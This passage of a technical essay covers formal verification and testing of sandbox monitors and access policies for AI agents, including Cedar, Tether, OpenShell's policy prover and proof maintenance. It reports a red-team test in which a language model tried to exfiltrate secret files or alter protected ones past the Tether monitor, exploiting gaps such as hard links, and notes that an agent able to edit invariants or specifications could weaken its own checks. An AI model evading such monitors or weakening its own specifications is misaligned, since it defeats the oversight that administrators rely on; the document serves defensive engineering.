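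If the generator chose a policy and an entity store independently at random, most policies would mention files that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling. The team's generator therefore creates a schema first, then entities that fit it, then policies about those entities. Even so, 35.5 per cent of the conditions it produced were just "true" or "false". A newer generator reduced this to 9.7 per cent.

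By 2024, the team had found 25 bugs in total:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems about the Lean model | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust program with the model | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust program directly | 11 |

In one case, the Rust program accepted network addresses with numbers in octal notation, in which 010 means 8, but the model didn't. A rule about a range of addresses could then apply to a different machine from the one its author intended. In another case, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid address.

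Finding the 11 bugs in the last row didn't require a formal model. Most were in the parser and the policy formatter, which the team tested by printing a policy, reading it back in and checking that nothing had changed. Three came from testing the claim that validated policies never cause type errors, before the team had finished proving it. Testing first makes sense because a random test takes minutes and a failed proof attempt can take days.

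Testing also missed bugs. The validator could run forever on an input that the generator was extremely unlikely to produce. Malformed policies could crash the parser, but the generator produced only well-formed ones. The most worrying miss was an error in how the Rust evaluator implemented `in`, the operator on which the rule about /work/tests depends. The theorems about the Lean model were correct, but the generator hadn't produced an input that triggered the error in the Rust code. The team has fixed all of these bugs, but they show that agreement on millions of inputs is weaker than a refinement proof.

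Torlak's team tests the Rust version of SymCert against the Lean one in the same way every day.

### Tether's fuzzing

Tether runs its verified policy directly, so the weak point is the component that turns system calls into abstract actions. Linux has many ways to copy a file, and if this component misses one of them, a copy of a secret file can be labeled Public.

Sistla and colleagues test the component by fuzzing. Each test starts with a randomly generated plan, such as copying the inventory to a temporary file and then copying that file over the status report. The fuzzer converts the plan directly into abstract actions, which serve as the correct answer. It also converts the plan into a shell script, picking a random method for each copy, such as `cp`, a chain of three `cat` commands, or a system call that moves data inside the kernel. Tether runs the script and infers the actions from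 its system calls. The monitor then processes both lists of actions under the same policy, and the fuzzer compares the decisions and final labels.

This finds errors only in methods that the fuzzer covers. The team therefore also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past the monitor in ten tasks. Five tasks were to send out a secret file and five were to change a protected one. Against the first version, 40 per cent of the attacks succeeded. One gap the team found was hard links, which give an existing file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, no attack succeeded.

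The team doesn't report how many fuzzing tests it ran. If each of the ten tasks counts as one independent trial, seeing no successes is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent. The experiment also excluded actions that Tether doesn't model. The results are good evidence that the method finds real gaps, but only weakly support the claim that none are left.

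### The trusted base

If the administrator protects the repair agent with a monitor like Tether, the guarantee depends on several things that no theorem covers:

| Component | What an error in it could do |
|---|---|
| The specification and the starting labels | The theorem protects the wrong files |
| The proof assistant's kernel and the axioms | A false theorem passes as proved |
| The compiler and the language's runtime | The monitor behaves differently from its definition |
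| The translation from system calls to actions | The monitor judges a different action from the real one |
| The network proxy and the file-system layer | An effect takes place before the monitor has decided |
| The operating system and the hardware | A program bypasses the monitor |

If a system relies on a solver, its proofs also depend on the correctness of the solver and the code that calls it. The proof kernel is probably the least worrying component, since it is small, and independent programs can recheck its work. The translation is the most worrying because it is specific to one product and must handle all the variety of Linux.

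Experience with verified systems supports this ranking. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and others found in their 2017 study were at the boundary between verified code and the unverified code around it, such as the code that handles the network and storage. More recently, a flaw that affected lean-zip, a compression library verified in Lean, was in Lean's runtime. Every compiled Lean program depends on that runtime, but the theorems about the library don't describe it.

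### A verified design and a verified program

A project can prove many theorems without any of them being about the program that customers run. McCann reports 454 theorems about Mashin, with no gaps in their proofs. The theorems are about a Rocq description of the production system, which is itself written in Elixir. They show that the design is sound relative to its specification, but they don't rule out mistakes in the Elixir code.

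McCann recognises this and tests the Elixir code against the Rocq description. He rewrote the description by hand as a 148-line program and compared it with the Elixir code on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th input exposed a bug in how the system decides which permissions a program has, which the system's ordinary tests had missed. After he fixed it, there were no further differences. The comparison could still miss a mistake that appears in both the handwritten program and the production code.

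McCann describes this as the same methodology as seL4's and as the strongest standard in the field. That is wrong, because seL4's C code has a refinement proof. Mashin's approach is closer to Cedar's. Part of it goes further than Cedar's, since he reports that the component making the permission decisions is now code that Rocq generated from the verified definitions. Users of that component still have to trust the code generator, the compiler and whatever passes requests to it.

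## Keeping specifications and proofs valid when requirements change

A proof about the repair agent covers one version of its policy, its tools and its specification. A month later, some of the libraries it needs may have moved to a second server, mirror.example, and the framework may have a new action for uploading reports. Somebody may have noticed that the specification doesn't forbid new test files, and the team may have upgraded its proof tools. Some of these changes make a proof fail even though the agent's behavior is still acceptable, and others leave it passing even though it now shows little about the agent's safety.

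| What changes | Example | What breaks | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement | The agent may also use mirror.example | The policy, and theorems that name the one permitted host | The monitor denies a download the agent needs |
| The system | The framework gains an upload action | The model, which has no rule for uploads | A compile error at best, otherwise nothing |
| The specification | It must also forbid new files in /work/tests | The old proof, which covers a weaker statement | A failed proof, if the program relied on the gap |
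| The proof tool | A new solver version searches in a different order | Only the search for a proof | Timeouts in code nobody has touched |

An existing proof remains valid when requirements change. The theorem that the agent connects only to packages.example stays true of the old policy after the company changes what it requires. Similarly, Lean still accepts the theorem `honest_wins` after a trainer lowers the discount factor below the bound the theorem assumes, but the theorem no longer applies to the training run.

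Adding new tools is more dangerous because it can make the model wrong without breaking any proofs. The earlier Lean model of the framework has one line for fetches and a final line, `| _ => s`, under which every other action leaves the state unchanged. If a programmer adds `upload` to the `Action` type, the final line also applies to uploads, so the model treats them as harmless and every proof about connections still passes. If the model has a separate line for each action instead, Lean rejects the definition until somebody states what an upload does.

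Lean can't give this warning about an effect that isn't in the type. For example, Linux's io_uring interface lets a program transfer data without the ordinary read and write system calls that Tether traces, so Sistla and colleagues block access to it.

If a corrected specification follows from the old one, the old proof can be reused with one extra step showing that the old specification implies the new one. A correction that strengthens the specification, such as forbidding new test files, needs a new proof. If that proof fails, the framework may have been allowing the agent to add test files all along.

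### When an old theorem carries over

The cheapest way to keep an invariant is to prove that the new policy allows nothing the old one denied. Let I be an invariant, such as "the tests are unchanged". Then

```
if    new(s, a) = allow  implies  old(s, a) = allow,  for all s and a
and   every session under the old policy preserves I
then  every session under the new policy preserves I
```

The proof is another induction over the session. Suppose I is true and the agent proposes an action a. If the new policy denies a, the state doesn't change, so I is still true. If the new policy allows a, the old policy would have allowed it too, and every step under the old policy preserves I.

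For policies that judge one request at a time, a solver can check the first condition, as Cedar's "implies" analysis does, and nobody has to prove I again. This works only for rules about what must not happen. Narrowing a policy can break a requirement such as "the agent can install a library", since a policy that denies everything is narrower than any other. The team therefore also needs examples of requests the policy must allow.

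### OpenShell's policy prover and a second host

NVIDIA applies this comparison in OpenShell, its open-source runtime for sandboxed agents. According to NVIDIA's overview, OpenShell locks a sandbox's file and process restrictions when it creates the sandbox, but can reload network rules while the agent is working. Network rules are therefore the most likely to change during a session.

The agent can ask for such a change itself if an administrator turns the feature on. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, a refused web request returns an error that lists the host, port, program, method and path. The agent uses these details to draft a rule, which it submits to a local address inside the sandbox. A developer approves or rejects the draft from outside the sandbox, and the agent can retry the request once the new rule is in force. A developer who rejects a draft can give a reason, such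 as that the rule should be limited to one directory, and the agent can use that reason to write a narrower rule.

The prover helps the developer decide. One of OpenShell's developers, zredlined, in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, proposed comparing each candidate policy with a maximum that the security team has approved. The solver looks for an action x such that

```
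candidate_allows(x)  and not  maximum_allows(x)
```

Here x is a record with fields including the program, host, port, protocol, method and path. If no such x exists, the candidate stays within the maximum. Otherwise the solver returns a specific action that the candidate allows but the maximum does not.

Suppose the repair agent asks for mirror.example. Leaving out the program, protocol and path, its current policy, the candidate and the security team's maximum are:

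```
current(x)    =  GET  ∧  port 443  ∧  host = packages.example
candidate(x)  =  current(x)  ∨  (GET ∧ port 443 ∧ host = mirror.example)
maximum(x)    =  GET  ∧  port 443  ∧  host ∈ { packages.example,

mirror.example,

docs.example }
```

Comparing the candidate with the current policy produces a counterexample, a GET request to mirror.example, which is the access the agent asked for. Comparing with the previous version is useful for checking a rewrite or a deletion, but any permission that allows something new will fail it. Comparing the candidate with the maximum gives "unsatisfiable", so the second host is acceptable. If the agent had asked for `*.example` instead, the solver could have returned a request to attacker.example.

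A fixed maximum also limits the combined effect of small extensions, which may each look reasonable next to the previous version but add up to something nobody would have approved. If every version of the rules stays within the maximum, the maximum allows every action in a session, however many times OpenShell reloads the rules. An invariant proved once for the maximum therefore covers the whole session.

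A rule can be within the maximum and still be much wider than the task needs. If OpenShell refused one download, `/date/2.1.zip` on mirror.example, a rule allowing every path on the server is excessive. zredlined's proposal therefore adds a budget based on the refused request. One update may add one endpoint and one program, with exactly the host and method observed, and a wildcard may replace at most one segment of the path. Under this budget `/date/*` is acceptable, but `/date/**`, which matches any depth, is not. Adding POST is also over budget. Somebody has to decide what counts as narrow and set the budget accordingly before a solver can check rules against it.

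zredlined (2026) marked the prototype in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* as a draft that is not ready to merge. It covers raw connections, ordinary web requests and WebSockets. It treats a change from inspected requests to a raw connection as a large extension even if the host stays the same, because a raw connection can carry any method and any path. It doesn't yet model deny rules, internet address ranges or tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. If a policy uses one of these, the prototype returns "Unsupported" instead of approving it. The prototype can't yet evaluate a case from the proposal in which the maximum forbids POST requests under /admin and the agent asks for one, but it doesn't approve the agent's request.

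NVIDIA's *OpenShell* now describes the policy prover as one of the runtime's four main parts and claims results only about "modeled permissions". The prover has its own model of the rules, separate from the code that enforces them. The prototype's 64 tests check that model on examples, which is much weaker than the proof that connects SymCert's formulas to Cedar.

How much this matters depends on who acts on the result. NVIDIA's documentation for the advisor states that it grants nothing automatically. But zredlined (2026) described a change in May 2026 that has the gateway run the prover on the difference between the old and new policies. If there are no new findings, the gateway approves the request in about a second. Otherwise, a reviewer receives the findings as evidence.

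A new policy can allow new actions even when the prover reports no new findings. The first version of the prover, described in *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (zredlined, 2026), checked for two kinds of problem, which were routes by which data can leave the sandbox without inspection and ways to write through a connection meant to be read-only. Automatic approval based on such a list can miss problems that aren't on it. A containment check against an approved maximum would be a safer basis for approving requests without human review, once it covers the features that real policies use.

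### Theorems that later rules cannot undo

A new rule can unintentionally break an existing guarantee. Google's example for its CEL verifier is a policy that decides which workloads may run on a cluster. The invariant is that requests that are neither approved nor made by an administrator must fail. The policy checks its conditions in order, and a new condition at the top admits any privileged workload to production. The verifier finds a privileged production request with no approval, which the new condition admits before the policy reaches the approval check. The team has to rerun the verifier after every edit, because the next condition could also break the invariant.

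Some policy languages make part of this rechecking unnecessary. In Tether, no later rule can override a policy included with `require`, and Sistla and colleagues proved this once for all policies. They order policies by permissiveness:

```
Π₁ ⊑ Π₂   if, for every state S and action a,
          Π₁ allows a in S  implies  Π₂ allows a in S
```

This is the condition in the carry-over theorem, so an invariant of Π₂ is also an invariant of Π₁. Their benchmark policy allows whatever no rule forbids. Adding a rule to such a policy can only produce more denials, so all seven invariants still hold without a new proof. Adding a rule to a policy that denies by default can allow something new, because an action that matched no rule before may now match one that permits it. Relaxing a condition or adding a path to a list of exceptions can also allow new actions, and the team then has to prove the invariants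 again.

### Keeping change in the data

The theorem `only_packages` mentions packages.example by name, so a second host makes both the statement and the proof obsolete. The author can avoid this by making the list of hosts a parameter:

```
def step (H : List String) (s : State) : Action → State
  | .fetch h => if h ∈ H then { s with downloads := h :: s.downloads } else s
  | _        => s

def run (H : List String) (s : State) (acts : List Action) : State :=
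  acts.foldl (step H) s

theorem only_listed (H : List String) (acts : List Action) :
    ∀ h ∈ (run H {} acts).downloads, h ∈ H
```

Adding mirror.example to H now needs no new proof, because the theorem holds for every list. But it also holds if H contains attacker.example, so someone has to review the list. A solver can compare the list with an approved maximum, and this check is quicker than a proof and can run on every change. The wildcard line is safe only while `fetch` is the one action that connects to anything.

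Tether's benchmark policy also stores its hosts as data, and the invariant about connections refers to "the task's declared hosts" instead of naming particular hosts. OpenShell's prover keeps its descriptions of what each program can do in separate registry files that users can replace.

Some changes can't be handled by updating data alone, though. A new tool usually has a new kind of permission, and somebody has to define what that permission means. In *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, zredlined plans separate work on connectors for Slack, Discord and Telegram, and more for MCP tools.

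### Versioning the parts together

If a policy and its specification are stored separately, someone can update the policy without updating the proof, which then covers only the old version. The simplest protection is to keep the policy, specification, proofs and tests in one repository, along with the version numbers of the proof tools, and to release only when they all pass together, as the Cedar team already does.

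Google's format puts the invariants in the same file as the policy, so an automated check can test every proposed change against them. But an agent that is allowed to edit the file can also delete an invariant that blocks its change. The administrator should require human approval for edits to the invariants, even if the agent can change the rules freely.

It also helps to know which version of a policy was running when something went wrong. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox runs fully on-premise with auditable policy-as-code* (2026) advertises a revision history for OpenShell policies and a hash of the policy in effect. An auditor can use the hash, a short fingerprint computed from the policy's text, to match a log entry to the exact policy that somebody checked.

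### Proofs that stop working by themselves

A proof can fail even when the code, policy and specification are unchanged. This mostly affects tools that use an SMT solver to find the proof again each time. Suppose a specification includes the rule that if one directory is above a second, and the second is above a file, then the first is above the file. Because the rule covers all directories, the solver has to choose which ones to apply it to, and each application can produce new facts to which the rule also applies. The solver makes these choices by heuristics, under a time limit. Renaming a variable or reordering two assumptions can change these choices, and a proof that took three seconds may then run out of time.

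When a proof times out after a solver upgrade, the timeout doesn't show whether the claim is false. The user can rerun the unchanged code with the old version of the solver, and if it passes, the upgrade caused the failure. Analyses such as Cedar's have this problem less often because they avoid statements about all directories. Lean's kernel checks proofs without searching for them, but a tactic in a Lean proof may stop working when the library it uses changes.

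Programmers can make a solver's search easier by adding assertions, which are intermediate facts that the solver proves first and then uses. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes some memory-copying code that he had proved with assertions about seven years earlier in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The unchanged code no longer passed under the latest prover. He knew he had to run the prover, find the failed checks, allow the prover more time and adjust the assertions, but he estimated that this would take several days and kept putting it off.

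In the end he gave the task to an AI agent, together with his original blog post about the proof. After some discussion of strategy, the agent worked for about an hour, mostly running the prover, and the proof passed. He then asked for a proof that needed less effort, and the agent got it to pass with a limit of 120 seconds per check instead of 600. That should make it less likely to fail at the next upgrade, since it has more room before the limit.

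Ochem is Chief Product Officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. This is also only one success, with no record of how often the method fails. The case was favourable because the specification didn't change, the old assertions contained most of the reasoning, and he knew the code was correct. But those conditions hold for any proof that fails only because of a tool upgrade, so the method may well work for many such proofs.

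The kind of change should determine what the agent may edit. After a tool upgrade, the agent needs to change only assertions and other hints, and a reviewer can reject anything else. This is mostly safe because the prover has to prove each new assertion, except that in SPARK it accepts an `Assume` statement without proof. After a change of requirement, a person should approve the new specification before the agent repairs the proof, because an agent that may edit both can always finish by weakening the specification.

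### Tether's revision loop

Sistla and colleagues used a language model to revise the policy. The model proposes a set of rules based on a description of the environment and the safety goals. The team tests the proposal on recorded runs to find which rules need improvement, and checks in Lean whether the seven invariants still hold. The model uses the results in its next proposal, and the process repeats until the policy satisfies every invariant without blocking too much harmless work.

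Each check in Lean starts from a short query that names the policy, a condition on the starting state and a bad state that no sequence of allowed actions may reach. For secrets, it looks like this:

```
assume:  T.C ⊑ Sensitive
bad:     ¬(T.C ⊑ Sensitive)
```

The invariants catch policies that allow too much, and the recorded runs catch policies that block harmless work. Suppose the repair agent's key file is labeled Secret, and the policy keeps stopping harmless searches that open every file in a directory. The model proposes exempting the search program from the rule about reading secrets. The harmless runs now pass, but the agent can read the key with a single search. That search raises T to Secret, so the proof fails with the search as the counterexample. A policy that denies everything would satisfy all seven invariants but fail the harmless runs.

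The loop keeps the invariants fixed while the rules change. If the company decides that the agent may read some secrets after all, the invariant is out of date, and a person has to change it before the loop can find a suitable policy. Otherwise, the model would keep failing to prove a property the company no longer wants.

### Can proofs keep up with agents?

Formal verification earned its reputation on software that hardly changes, so someone could object that it is too slow for AI agents, whose tools and tasks change every week. Jane Street, a trading firm, long thought that formal methods weren't worth the effort outside special cases such as hardware design. It cites seL4, where each of the 8,700 lines of C needed about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. At that rate, a 200-line change would take 100 person-days.

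The seL4 figure is for a first proof from many years ago, so we can't use it to estimate how much work a change takes. A change can take much less work than the first proof if most of the old lemmas still hold, or more if it breaks an invariant that the whole proof relies on. SymCert is a better guide, since extending it to later additions to Cedar took from a few minutes to eight days. But an administrator who adds a host doesn't change the language, so they need only a quick solver query.

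Policies were slow to develop even before anyone tried to prove things about them. Sistla and colleagues recall that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. This partly supports the objection, because much of the effort goes into deciding what to allow, and automated proof doesn't remove that work.

Using a coding agent seems to remove much of the work of verification. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), a supervised agent wrote 77,700 lines of SPARK, including cryptographic algorithms and the TLS 1.3 protocol for secure connections, and the prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations. Supervising the agent cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. Yet the proofs missed several critical defects. Making proofs cheaper doesn't help when nobody wrote down a requirement, and a team that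 can revise its code every day has more chances to miss one.

Agents can also help update specifications. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) reports on an agent that wrote and refined specifications for a recent version of pKVM, the hypervisor in Android. The specifications are executable C, so they support testing but not a complete proof. The agent found four previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's. The results are preliminary, but they concern the harder problem of specifying a system that has changed.

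The objection is weakest for new hosts, paths and labels, which need at most a solver query. It is also fairly weak for tool upgrades, if Ochem's experience is typical. It is strongest for new tools, because someone has to work out every effect a tool can have, and the safe choice is to block the tool until then. A team that adds a tool every week may reasonably decide to verify only the sandbox and network rules and test the rest.

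The evidence that proofs can be redone with little effort comes from single projects, and most of it, including Philipp's comparison, is about writing new proofs. Ochem repaired one proof, and Sistla and colleagues describe their loop without saying how many rounds or hours it took. None of these accounts follows a deployed agent for several months and reports how many changes needed a new proof, how long each repair took, and how often a repair weakened the specification without anyone noticing. Developers of a project with a long version history could collect these figures by replaying each past change, letting an agent repair the proofs with the specification locked, and recording the time and the failures.
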